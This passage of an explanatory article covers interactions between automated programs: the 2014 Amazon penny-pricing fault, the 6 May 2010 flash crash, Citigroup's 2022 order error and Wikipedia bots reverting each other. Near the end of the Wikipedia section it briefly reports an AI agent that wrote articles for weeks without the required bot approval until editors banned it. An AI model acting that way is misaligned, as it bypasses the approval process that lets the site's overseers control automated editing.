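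Ordinary undercutting seems an unlikely cause. Two programs cutting prices by 1% at a time would need more than 700 cuts to get from £13 to a penny, or one every five seconds for the whole hour. The prices of unrelated goods also collapsed at the same time. A fault in the program that all these sellers shared would explain why prices fell so quickly and across such different goods.

The low prices set off a cascade. Shoppers placed orders, and Amazon's warehouses began filling them. Sellers who shipped their own goods could cancel, but many had paid Amazon to store and ship for them. Stephen Palmer, who sold televisions and phones, told the Guardian about an order for 59 phones at a penny each. Amazon's warehouse marked it as dispatched 24 hours after Palmer had phoned to stop such orders.

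Even here, the listed prices overstate the damage. Craig Constantinides of the games retailer Go2Games told City AM (*Small businesses make plea to Amazon customers over 1p glitch*) that the fault had affected £358,000 of stock. Channel 4 News reported that £10,990.78 worth of it had shipped, for which customers paid £146.59. The loss was therefore about 3% of the stock at risk. Go2Games suspended the orders from its own warehouse but could not stop those that Amazon dispatched. Other sellers feared bankruptcy, and SCMP's *Amazon refuses to compensate retailers over 1p price glitch* quotes an email in which Amazon declined to reimburse them.

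Amazon already had a safeguard against pricing errors, but sellers could switch it off. The week before the 2014 fault, Amazon's British site had announced that from 14 January 2015 sellers could no longer opt out of all its checks. Sellers would have to set a minimum and maximum price for each product, or Amazon would apply its default rules. EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch* mentions a similar penny fault in 2012 that reportedly affected 100 sellers.

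*Potential pricing errors*, a help page by the repricing company Repricer.com, explains that Amazon takes a product off sale if a repricer sends a price outside these limits. This circuit breaker is separate from the repricer, so it can still work when a fault in the repricer could also disable a ceiling built into it.

### Later faults and experiments

In April 2018, Informed Repricer (2018) investigated why its program kept cutting the prices of some users who already held the Buy Box, the position on Amazon's product page that gets the sale when a customer clicks "Add to Cart". A small change meant to speed up the software had left the user's own seller number blank, so the program could no longer identify the user as the Buy Box holder. It apparently treated the user's own offer as a competitor's and repeatedly undercut it. If so, this was a feedback loop with only one participant. The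 engineers' first patch failed, but the price cuts stopped at the floor, the minimum price each user had set.

In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) built such limits into an experiment. Participants designed pricing rules on a dashboard modelled on commercial repricers, and pairs of these rules competed for 50 periods. A rule could add a fixed amount to the competitor's price, much as bordeebook's program added a percentage, but every price had to lie between 2 and 10. On average, prices stayed roughly level within each game, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often prices would escalate without limits. Designers also have to choose what a program does when it reaches a ceiling. In the experiment, it could stay there or drop to the minimum, from which a new climb could begin.

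Language models can also lead simpler programs to charge higher prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), models that competed with simple undercutting programs set high prices, and the programs responded to those instead of driving prices down to cost. profnath's program similarly undercut whatever price it found, however high. But the study measured how high prices settled, and it reported no runaway climb.

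*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) measured instability more directly, in simulated markets where language models traded an asset with a known underlying value. The average squared gap between the price and that value was 0.001 when all the traders ran on DeepSeek V3, 0.05 when they ran on Llama 3.3 70B, and 113.8 when they ran on the older Llama 3.1 70B, whose traders produced severe price bubbles. These models are from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones, but they show how much the outcome can depend on which model the traders share. In several markets that mixed two models, the mispricing was between the levels each model produced alone.

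## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5% to 6% in a few minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. Some shares briefly sold for a cent. The two booksellers' programs changed their prices about once a day, and apparently nobody bought at the extreme prices. Trading programs in financial markets can react to one another within milliseconds, and the prices they reach are prices that somebody has paid.

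The fall began in the market for futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something on a later date at a price fixed now. The crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Each contract was worth about $55,000. A market has high liquidity when people can trade large amounts quickly without moving the price much. High-frequency traders use fast programs to buy and sell in large volumes and rarely hold much for long.

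Staff of the SEC and the CFTC, which regulate US share and futures markets, wrote the main official account. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* gives the release date as 30 September, nearly five months after the crash. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints the summary, which gives all times in Eastern Time.

### From 2:32 to 2:45 p.m.

Investors had been nervous since the morning because of the European debt crisis. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones index of large US companies had lost about 2.5%, and buyers were becoming scarce. Buy orders in the E-mini's order book, the list of offers to buy or sell that nobody has yet accepted, had fallen from nearly $6 billion early in the day to $2.65 billion.

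At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which press reports identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. Its program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. The company had sold at least as many contracts in one day before, using a mix of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell then, compared with about 20 minutes for the 75,000 sold on 6 May.

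High-frequency traders were probably among the first buyers. They built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, also bought. They paired each purchase of E-minis with a sale of the underlying shares or of SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, which spread the fall from the futures exchange to the stock exchanges. The E-mini and SPY each fell about 3% in those four minutes.

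High-frequency traders then began to pass contracts rapidly among themselves. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The E-mini lost another 1.7% in this time. By 2:45:28 the order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the amount at the start of the day.

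### How the 9% rule could feed on itself

The seller's program treated trading volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb. This is reasonable on most days, since more trading usually means more buyers. But volume counts every trade, so a single contract traded five times adds five to the total.

High-frequency traders exchanged 27,000 contracts in those 14 seconds, which under the 9% rule would allow the program to sell about 2,430 more. But these traders had added only about 200 contracts to their holdings, and the remaining buy orders could not have absorbed even half of the new sales. If the staff counted each trade between two high-frequency traders twice, once for the buyer and once for the seller, the program could sell only about 1,215 more, which is still more than the remaining buy orders could absorb.

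The gain of this loop depends on how often contracts change hands. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to *N* contracts being traded within a minute, counting the sale itself. The program then sells 0.09*N* further contracts in the next minute, so the gain is 0.09*N*, which reaches 1 when *N* is about 11.

| Contracts traded per contract sold (*N*) | Gain | Total sales from one contract, counting itself |
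|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 12 | 1.08 | grows until the order is complete |

The published volume figures are not enough to determine *N* for 6 May, because much of the trading would have taken place without the program. Even with a gain above 1, the program would have stopped after selling 75,000 contracts.

The 14-second burst also came too late to explain much of the fall, because it ended one second before the exchange paused trading. The loop had more time to operate between 2:41 and 2:44, when high-frequency traders traded nearly 140,000 contracts. The program's nine percent share of that volume would be 12,600 contracts, or 6,300 if the 140,000 counts both sides of each trade. The staff found that the program sold faster as volume rose, even though other investors had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales.

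### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) describes this circuit breaker, which CME calls Stop Logic. It guards against cascades of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. One sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. If a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, or about 0.6% at that day's prices, the exchange halts trading before the move happens. During the pause traders can enter, change or cancel orders. An auction then sets a new opening price.

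The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to climb. The seller's program kept selling until about 2:51. Based on the staff's figures, it had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, or roughly 2,600 a minute, and it sold the other 40,000 in about five and a half minutes afterwards, or more than 7,000 a minute. It sold nearly three times as fast while the price was rising, and enough buyers had returned to absorb the sales. The program's speed alone therefore cannot account for the earlier fall.

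The staff and the exchange both credit the pause with giving buyers time to return. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, a separate paper with the same main title, are less certain. They found that public reports of SPY trades began arriving late at about the time the crash started. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could again tell old prices from new ones. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary and accept that the pause may have been necessary for the labels to change. The labels changed shortly after the pause, so the timing alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

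The pause did not restore the normal links between the markets. Before the pause, orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange typically shifted within 7 or 8 milliseconds of a price change in Chicago. Aldrich and colleagues found no such response afterwards until about 2:55. For roughly three minutes, buyers of SPY consistently paid more than the equivalent E-mini price, and the gap reached five index points or more.

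### The second crisis, in single shares

While the E-mini was recovering, many individual shares were still falling. Many firms that normally offer to buy and sell shares all day had programs that paused automatically after the sudden drop. People at these firms had to decide whether it was safe to resume. They worried that the prices might be errors, that exchanges might later cancel some of their trades, or that there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some offered worse prices, and a significant number left the market altogether.

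Sell orders kept arriving, many of them small investors' stop orders that the earlier fall had triggered. Brokers who usually filled such orders themselves sent most of them to the exchanges, where few buyers remained.

Some shares then sold at absurd prices because of stub quotes. Exchange rules required certain firms to offer both a buying and a selling price at all times, so a firm that did not want to trade would post a stub quote, a price it expected nobody to accept, such as one cent. An investor who had asked to sell at whatever price was available could now get one cent a share. Shares in the consulting company Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Stub quotes also affected purchases, and some trades took place at $100,000 a share.

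Such trades were rare. Of about 2 billion shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00, over 98% changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, were at least 60% away from that price, and the exchanges cancelled them after the market closed. A sale at half the earlier price still stood. Many traders told the staff that it was unclear how the exchanges had chosen the 60% threshold.

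### What the high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether high-frequency traders behaved differently during the crash. Traders in the E-mini cannot see who is on the other side of a deal, but the researchers, who had all worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, had records that identified the buying and selling accounts in every trade from 3 to 6 May. The records covered more than 15,000 accounts.

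Kirilenko and colleagues classified the high-frequency traders by their behaviour on the three days before the crash, so that the crash could not affect the grouping. They first looked for intermediaries, accounts that bought and sold throughout the day without building up large holdings. An intermediary had to trade at least ten contracts on one of those days. Its end-of-day net position could average no more than 5% of its trading volume, and its holdings could stray only slightly from that position during the day. The 16 intermediaries with the most trades became the high-frequency group, which accounted for about 34% of all volume. They called the rest market makers, of whom 189 were active on an average day.

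They then compared each group's net purchases, second by second, with price changes in the same second and the 20 seconds before. High-frequency traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, while market makers tended to do the opposite. During the crash, the market makers' pattern changed significantly, but the high-frequency traders' did not. Neither group took on much risk. Together they never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000.

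The records also suggest how the fast traders made money. On the three days before the crash, they made about 34% of the purchases in which a buyer accepted an existing offer. Their share was 58% in the last 100 contracts before a price rise and only 15% in the first 100 after it. Kirilenko and colleagues think the fast traders were accepting offers that slower traders had not had time to update.

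The 16 accounts seem to have traded in the crash much as they did on ordinary days. As with the server and the resending program described earlier, nothing had to malfunction for the interaction to do harm. Selling into a falling market can add to the fall, but the study does not show how much these accounts' selling did. Prices and holdings affect each other, and Kirilenko and colleagues make no claim about which caused which. Their data also include only completed trades, which do not show buyers withdrawing their orders, a large part of the problem by 2:45.

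Kirilenko and colleagues quote the staff report as putting the start of the sale at 2:32 "CT", or Central Time, but the time in the report is Eastern. Their own analysis uses the correct Central equivalent, 13:32.

### Whether the big order caused the crash

The staff concluded that a large automated sale can trigger extreme price movements in a stressed market, especially if the program ignores price. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, replied the day after the report came out. It pointed out that the order made up less than 9% of the volume while it was being executed, and less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes before the market hit its low. It also said that more than half of the order was executed while the market was rising. CME had an interest in defending its market and a customer's use of it, but the staff's figures agree with the last point, and the other two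 don't contradict the report.

The low shares result partly from the rule. The program calculated its sales from the previous minute's volume, so it lagged whenever trading sped up. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9% of the earlier minute's volume is only 4.5% of the current minute's.

The total volume also includes the contracts that fast traders passed back and forth. Net sales by fundamental sellers, the investors who were reducing their holdings that day, are a better baseline for judging how much pressure the order put on the price.

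| Measure | The order's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All E-mini volume on 6 May | 1.3% | CME Group |
| Volume while the order ran | under 9% | CME Group |
| Sales in the steepest 3½ minutes | under 5% | CME Group |
| Net sales by fundamental sellers, 2:32 to 2:45 | up to 44% | calculated from MarketWatch |

In those 13 minutes fundamental sellers sold over 80,000 contracts net, including the program's 35,000, while fundamental buyers bought only about 50,000. The program's sales exceeded this gap of about 30,000, which makes its order much more important than its share of total volume suggests. Even without the program, the market might not have balanced, because some of the buyers may have come only after the price had dropped.

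Another defence of the order, which Kirilenko and colleagues attribute to the market data company Nanex, is that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, two finance researchers who obtained data from Waddell & Reed, found that this was true of only half its orders. The other half were market orders, which sell at once at the best available price.

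A comparison with 9 August 2011, another day of market stress, supports the staff's view. The exchange handled a record number of messages that day, and Aldrich and colleagues found that the E-mini's price followed a similar path in the same hour of the afternoon, but without the sudden plunge. A stressed market with heavy message traffic was therefore not enough to cause a crash. The seller's earlier order shows that a sale of this size was not enough either, at least when spread over five hours. The best-supported explanation is that the crash required both the fast sale and the shortage of buyers.

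### Broken links between markets

*The flash crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) offers an explanation for the shortage of buyers. Arbitrageurs normally connect a seller in one market with buyers in others by buying where the price is low and selling where it is higher. If they stop, a large seller has to rely on the buyers in one market. *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) reports that prices for the same share drifted unusually far apart across exchanges seconds before the steepest falls. This happened in the E-mini and SPY and in the 31 shares that crashed hardest.

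In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen writes that the shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash. At the widest gap, sellers of the E-mini were asking over 1% less than buyers were offering for SPY. Yueshen estimates that the gap cost the large seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or about 2% to 6% of its order's value. The seller may therefore have been among the biggest losers in a crash that its own order may have helped cause.

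The breakdown of arbitrage between markets explains the last stage of the fall better than its beginning. Aldrich and colleagues cite a finding that arbitrage broke down at roughly 2:44:27, about a minute before the pause, when the E-mini had already been falling steeply for over three minutes. A communications failure seems unlikely, because Nasdaq orders were still responding to Chicago prices at the usual speed. Aldrich and colleagues suggest that arbitrageurs may have reached their risk limits, since each had to keep buying E-minis and selling shares in a market that moved only one way. They offer this explanation for the minutes after the pause, but the same strain would have been building during the fall. Menkveld and Yueshen call their own evidence "suggestive".

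### The charges against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader in London, at the request of the US Department of Justice. The CFTC (2015) accused Sarao of spoofing, which means placing orders you intend to cancel to give other traders a false impression of supply or demand. Sarao had allegedly modified a trading program to keep four to six very large sell orders in the E-mini's order book. The program moved the orders with the market to keep them at least three or four price levels away from the best offer, where other traders could see them but were unlikely to fill them. On 6 May 2010 it allegedly ran for more than two hours before the steep fall and put close to $200 million of pressure on the price.

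Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. According to the CFTC (2016), Sarao also admitted in a proposed settlement to manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May. Sarao was sentenced to a year of home detention (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020). The admissions establish that Sarao broke the law, but a negotiated settlement is weak evidence of how much Sarao's orders contributed to the crash.

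To estimate the effect, Aldrich and colleagues compared the balance of buy and sell orders in each five-second interval with the price change in the next interval, using 34 trading days between April 2010 and August 2011. An extra 2,400 contracts on the sell side, at the price levels Sarao used, was associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent). Even if that fall had repeated every five seconds for two hours, it would have totalled only about 19 basis points, while the E-mini lost about 500 in the crash. The relationship was statistically significant only when the sample included 6 May, which could mean that Sarao's program happened to be active on a day when prices fell for other reasons.

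An average over mostly ordinary days might still miss a rare effect. If buyers were already close to withdrawing, seeing more sell orders could have made some of them leave. Aldrich and colleagues concede that they cannot disprove this, but add that any of millions of other actions that day could have had the same effect. They conclude that Sarao's orders are highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen such a result. In their own simulation, a large sale in poor market conditions produced crashes, as in the staff's explanation.

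### The Citigroup error of 2 May 2022

The trigger was much clearer in an incident at Citigroup's London business on 2 May 2022. A trader meant to sell a collection of shares worth $58 million but entered the order incorrectly. According to the FCA, one of the two British regulators that later fined the firm, this created an order for $444 billion, more than 7,000 times the intended amount.

Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order and let the other $189 billion through to a selling program. Better Regulation, a service that summarises regulatory notices, reports that pop-up messages warned the trader about the amount but that poor design let the trader override them. The program sold $1.4 billion of shares across European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order.

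The program sold 24 times the intended amount, but less than 1% of the order it had received. It was designed to sell in portions over the rest of the day, which gave the trader time to notice the typing error. A program that tried to sell everything at once would have done far more damage.

Caproasia's *UK Regulators Fine Citigroup $79 Million for European Fat-Finger Equity Trade Error* (2024) attributes an 8% fall within minutes to the sale. The main Swedish share index fell by about that much, but European shares as a whole fell much less. Stephenson Harwood's *All fingers and thumbs* notes that the error happened on a British public holiday. There were probably fewer buyers than usual that day, so although the sale triggered the fall, how much other programs added to it is a separate question.

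In the Citigroup case, investigators could trace the trigger to one firm. The unintended sale would not have happened without the mistyped order, whereas in 2010 the large order was deliberate and lawful, and many others were selling too. The British regulators still focused on the conditions that had let the error through. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) fined Citigroup £33.88 million for breaches that included the rule on controls for automated trading. The Financial Conduct Authority fined it a further £27.77 million for related failings.

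### Price limits after 2010

The United States had circuit breakers for the whole stock market in 2010, but they required a 10% fall in the Dow, and on 6 May the index fell slightly less than that. CME's pause applied only to its own contracts. No common rule stopped trading in an individual stock on all exchanges at once.

In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial rule for shares in the S&P 500. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, every US exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes. The SEC extended the trial in September to about a thousand large companies and some funds. Such a pause starts only after the price has moved, so some investors may already have traded at a bad price. The SEC and CFTC staff therefore suggested a "limit up/limit down" rule, which would block trades outside a set price range and let trading continue within it.

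The SEC approved this rule in 2012, exchanges began to apply it in 2013, and the SEC made it permanent in 2019. The permitted range follows the share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the range for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The SEC had also banned stub quotes in late 2010, so a $40 share should no longer sell for a cent.

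The limits for the whole market changed in 2013 as well. They now depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close. A fall of 7% stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% does so again, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The SEC made these thresholds permanent in 2022. On 6 May 2010, the main indices had lost over 4% before the sudden fall of 5% to 6%, so a 7% limit would have stopped trading about halfway through that fall. The new limits first stopped trading in March 2020, on four days at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

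## Wikipedia bots that undo each other's edits

Wikipedia publishes the edit history of its pages, including edits by bots, whereas only regulators and a few researchers could see who traded with whom during the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Wikipedia's bots are programs that volunteers run to repair links, check spelling, undo vandalism and do other repetitive jobs. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) reports that bots usually make up less than 0.1% of a language edition's users but made about 15% of all edits in 2014.

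Unlike repricers and trading programs, these bots do not compete. Taha Yasseri, one of the researchers on that study, told the Oxford Internet Institute that the bots follow the same rules and are all meant to improve the encyclopedia, so their antagonism was surprising. Other researchers have since questioned whether most of the reverts were antagonistic.

### A loop that ran for two and a half years

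A revert is an edit that restores an earlier version of a page, undoing every change made since. A bot can revert another bot without checking who made the change, because it only looks for text that breaks its rule.

*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) describes a loop between two bots, Mathbot and FrescoBot. Mathbot updated 54 index pages of mathematicians and mathematical topics every day. When it added a link, it wrote the title twice, once as the destination and once as the display text. FrescoBot, which ran every month or two, removed such needless repetition, and Mathbot's next update put it back. The two bots made 41 back-and-forth reverts between April 2010 and October 2012.

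Like the exchange between two out-of-office programs, this loop neither grew nor died away, but each round took weeks instead of seconds. Readers could not have noticed it, because both forms of the link look the same on the page. Other editors were unlikely to notice it either, because Wikipedia's list of recent changes hides bot edits by default, according to the site's bot policy. The loop ended when someone raised it on a discussion page and the developer fixed it.

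### Counting reverts in 13 languages

Tsvetkova and colleagues studied how often bots undid each other's edits in 13 language editions of Wikipedia, from the site's launch in January 2001 to 2010, or to 2011 for some editions. They identified 1,549 bots by searching for account names containing "bot", adding accounts with official bot status and checking the results.

To find reverts, the researchers computed a hash, a short code derived from a page's full text, for every version of every article. If the fourth version has the same hash as the first, the fourth edit restored the first version's text. They counted this as one revert, of whoever made the second version. They excluded cases in which a bot reverted itself or its owner.

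The table shows some of the figures from the 2016 preprint of the study by Tsvetkova and colleagues. A pair of editors counts as mutual if each reverted the other at least once.

| Group | Reverts per editor | Reverts per 1,000 edits | Mutual pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English bots | 105 | 2 | 46% |
| German bots | 24 | 4 | 43% |
| Portuguese bots | 185 | 6 | 57% |
| Arabic bots | 162 | 11 | 60% |
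| English human editors | 3 | 79 | 9% |

The ranking of Wikipedia's language editions by how often their bots revert each other depends on whether reverts are counted per bot or per edit. Portuguese bots made almost eight times as many reverts of other bots per bot as German ones did, but they also edited far more, so their rate per edit was about one and a half times as high. English bots made four times as many reverts per bot as German bots, but half as many per edit. Human editors reverted each other far more often per edit than bots did.

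Bots were also slower than people to revert each other. Successive reverts between two bots were typically about a month apart, whereas the gaps between people's reverts clustered around two minutes, a day and a year. Tsvetkova and colleagues attribute this partly to bots working through articles in sequence, and partly to a rule that usually required ten seconds between edits. At that rate a bot can change about 260,000 pages in a month, so it may take weeks to return to the same page.

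The number of reverts between bots rose throughout the period, and the share of pairs in which each bot reverted the other did not fall. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bot owners had not learned to spot conflicts faster. They described the bots as prone to "continuous disagreement", but added that reverts were a small part of what bots did.

### One page, read twice

One of the most intense conflicts was between two bots, Xqbot and DarknessBot, according to a news report republished by Columbia Engineering. In 2009 and 2010 they were in conflict on 3,629 articles. Xqbot undid more than 2,000 of DarknessBot's edits, and DarknessBot undid more than 1,700 of Xqbot's.

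Geiger and Halfaker traced the history of one of these pages, a redirect titled "Japan-United States relations" with a hyphen. A redirect only sends readers to an article with a different title. On 15 February 2009, Xqbot changed the page's destination from a title with an unspaced dash to one with spaces around the dash. Seven months later, DarknessBot restored the exact text Xqbot had replaced, and within a few minutes it made 24 similar reverts on other pages. Judging by this page's history alone, the two bots seem to follow conflicting rules about whether a dash needs spaces.

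The history of the article itself gives the missing half of the story.

| Date | Change to the article's title | Change to the redirect |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July 2008 | An editor replaces the hyphen with a dash | The new redirect points to the title with the dash |
| 15 February 2009 | A second editor adds spaces around the dash | Xqbot points it to the title with spaces |
| 15 September 2009 | A third editor removes the spaces | DarknessBot points it to the title without spaces |

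Each time someone renamed the article, the old title became a redirect too, so the hyphenated page led to a redirect instead of the article. Wikipedians call this a double redirect, and both bots used the same code to fix it. If Xqbot had happened to reach the page first in September, it would have undone its own earlier edit, and Tsvetkova and colleagues would not have counted the revert.

The totals for the two bots also fit this reading. Together they made about 3,700 reverts on 3,629 articles, or about one per article, so there cannot have been much back-and-forth on most of them.

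One way to tell upkeep from a feedback loop is to ask whether the bots would keep undoing each other's edits if people stopped editing. Xqbot and DarknessBot would have fixed the remaining double redirects and then stopped, because each new round needed a person to rename the article again. Mathbot and FrescoBot would have continued indefinitely. The log of a single page shows which account changed which words and when, but telling upkeep from a loop also requires knowing the bots' rules and what happened on other pages.

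### Sorting the reverts by purpose

Geiger and Halfaker used the same kind of hash comparison to find 924,945 reverts between bots in seven language editions from 2001 to 2016, including 561,936 in articles. Both had contributed to Wikipedia for more than ten years and had worked for the foundation that runs it, which gave them useful knowledge of the bots but also some stake in the site's reputation.

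They first looked for signs of a fight. In articles, the median revert came 62 days after the edit it undid, and about 94% of reverts drew no revert in return on the same page. This is consistent with the high share of mutual pairs in the earlier study, which looked at each pair across a whole edition. In that study, two bots count as a mutual pair even if one reverted the other on a page about Estonia and was reverted by it a year later on a page about Niels Bohr.

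Geiger and Halfaker classified the reverts by purpose, using edit summaries, the short notes that accompany edits. They wrote more than 60 text patterns to sort the summaries and checked random samples against the actual changes. In articles, 95.8% of the reverts were link upkeep. Some fixed double redirects, and others maintained interlanguage links, which lead from an article to its counterparts in other languages.

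Many of the other reverts were also routine. When an administrator locks a page against editing, one bot adds a notice and another removes it when the lock expires. These reverts are most common 7 and 30 days after the notice is added, which are the most common lengths of a lock. Outside the articles, one page of reports about suspected vandals accounted for 54,946 reverts, because some bots add reports and others delete those that administrators have dealt with.

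How much conflict remains depends on the definition of conflict. The second row of this table is the sum of counts that Geiger and Halfaker published by type of task.

| Reverts in articles that count as conflict | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All reverts between bots | 561,936 | 100% |
| Repeated reverts by the same pair on a page, within 180 days of the edit | 30,642 | 5.5% |
| Known fights, unexplained reverts and those with "revert" in the summary | about 19,700 | 3.5% |
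| Reverts that meet both of the last two conditions | 3,007 | 0.5% |

Geiger and Halfaker estimate about 0.5%, with 4% as a cautious upper limit. The lower figure misses any conflict that ended after one revert or moved very slowly. Their sample also includes a huge clean-up in 2013, which inflates the total, but leaving out that whole year would raise the share of known conflicts in English articles from 1.4% to at most 2.3%.

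A more serious weakness is that a summary states what the developer intended the bot to do, which may differ from what it did. In July 2016 a bot called CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies to references whose links had died. Because of a bug, it deleted parts of the references instead, but still gave the summary "Rescuing 1 sources". AnomieBOT, which repairs broken references, restored them, and CyberBot II removed them again. The two bots made 396 reverts on 15 pages, including 41 in four days on an article about the Central African Republic's foreign relations. After several Wikipedians complained, the developer switched CyberBot II off and fixed the bug.

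The two teams also give different explanations for the reverts of interlanguage links, which make up more than half of the 30,642 repeated reverts. Tsvetkova and colleagues suspect that the bots clashed because the language editions had slightly different naming rules. Geiger and Halfaker attribute the reverts to people who renamed pages back and forth, but they describe this only in general terms, without a history as detailed as the Japan page's. Some of these exchanges may therefore have been real loops. Even if all the repeated reverts were part of real loops, they would make up only about one revert in eighteen, so Geiger and Halfaker are right that a raw count greatly exaggerates the conflict.

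Both teams had the complete public log, unlike in other cases, where missing records leave the cause open. They disagreed because a revert shows that text changed but not why, and calling it "conflict" is a judgement about the reason. *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, a later study of four bots by Newcomb and Mangane, found the same problem with reverts by people. When a person reverted one of AnomieBOT's edits to an article, the revert also removed a human edit in 93% of cases. In most of the cases Newcomb and Mangane examined, someone had objected to another person's text, and reverting it removed the bot's small repair as well.

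### Approval and shared rules

On English Wikipedia, a bot needs permission for each task from the Bot Approvals Group, a volunteer committee that has existed in some form since 2004. The operator has to describe the task and show that other editors want it done. A supervised trial usually follows. Under the current policy, a bot should make no more than 20 edits a minute without explicit approval, and its operator must repair any damage it causes. Many bots have a stop button that other editors can use, and any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions.

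It is hard to measure how many conflicts this has prevented. The median time before one bot reverted another in English articles rose from 26 days in 2008 to 299 days in 2016, which suggests fewer quick exchanges. Geiger and Halfaker name stronger bot policies as one possible reason, but the removal of old interlanguage links would have had the same effect. They also report that every genuine conflict they came across had already been found and resolved by Wikipedians.

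Shared rules seem to prevent loops more directly. Several bots can fix double redirects at the same time because they are all programmed to produce the same correct result. Once one has fixed a page, the others have nothing to change.

Approval is less effective against clashes between tasks that are harmless on their own, such as Mathbot's and FrescoBot's. It also cannot prevent people from giving approved bots contradictory instructions. In August 2009, editors decided to rename the category "Super NES games" to use the console's full name. An administrator told one bot, Cydebot, to move the articles to the new category but forgot to remove a notice that made another bot, RussBot, move them back. The bots undid each other's work until RussBot's developer, who was monitoring it closely, noticed and removed the notice.

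Some disputes require editors to decide what the bots should do. Mathbot's index pages linked to redirects, and other bots replaced those links because Wikipedia's guidelines discourage them. Mathbot's developer considered them useful. Dozens of editors debated this for two months and wrote 17,500 words before they agreed to keep separate lists for the mathematics editors.

The approval system also depends on people noticing bots that never applied. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes an AI agent that wrote articles until editors banned it. In a blog post quoted by Gizmodo, the agent wrote that it had edited for weeks without applying for approval.

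### Moving the language links to Wikidata

Until 2013, every article's text contained its own list of interlanguage links. An article that existed in 100 languages needed 99 links in each edition, or 9,900 in total, and renaming one version meant correcting 99 other pages. Wikidata, a shared database, replaced these lists with a single list, so renaming a version now requires only one correction.

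The Hungarian edition switched to Wikidata first, in January 2013, and the English one followed on 13 February. Pintscher (2013), in *Wikidata live on the English Wikipedia*, explained that the old links would still work, so nobody had to delete them at once. Deleting them could have started new loops. The Signpost (2013), Wikipedia's community newspaper, reported that Hungarian editors hesitated because bots that had not been updated might put the links back. Wikipedia's Wikidata interwiki RFC, a proposal for the English edition, would have told bots not to restore deleted links and allowed filters or blocks against those that did.

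Adam Shoreland, who worked for Wikimedia Deutschland, asked for permission to run the large clean-up with a bot called Addbot, which would delete links that Wikidata already held. The approvals group agreed within two days. Between 5 and 25 March, Addbot reverted 146,614 edits by other bots on English Wikipedia. The task drew no major objections, though it would be the largest bot fight on record if judged by reverts alone.

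Tsvetkova and colleagues believe that the conflict they observed ended with the move to Wikidata. Later counts support this more clearly for the Chinese edition than for the English one. In Chinese articles, where interlanguage links accounted for 89% of reverts between bots, such reverts fell from 19,089 in 2013 to 196 in 2016. In English articles they fell from 99,694 to 13,245 over the same period, close to the 2010 figure of 13,512. Double redirects, which can form when people rename pages, accounted for 45% of the English reverts, and Wikidata does not prevent them.

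## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

Cloud companies use automated programs to keep internet names pointing to the right computers. Late on 19 October 2025, two such programs at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage, left the name of a widely used database without any addresses. Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but the failure had already spread to other automated systems, and launches of new servers did not fully return to normal for another 11 hours.

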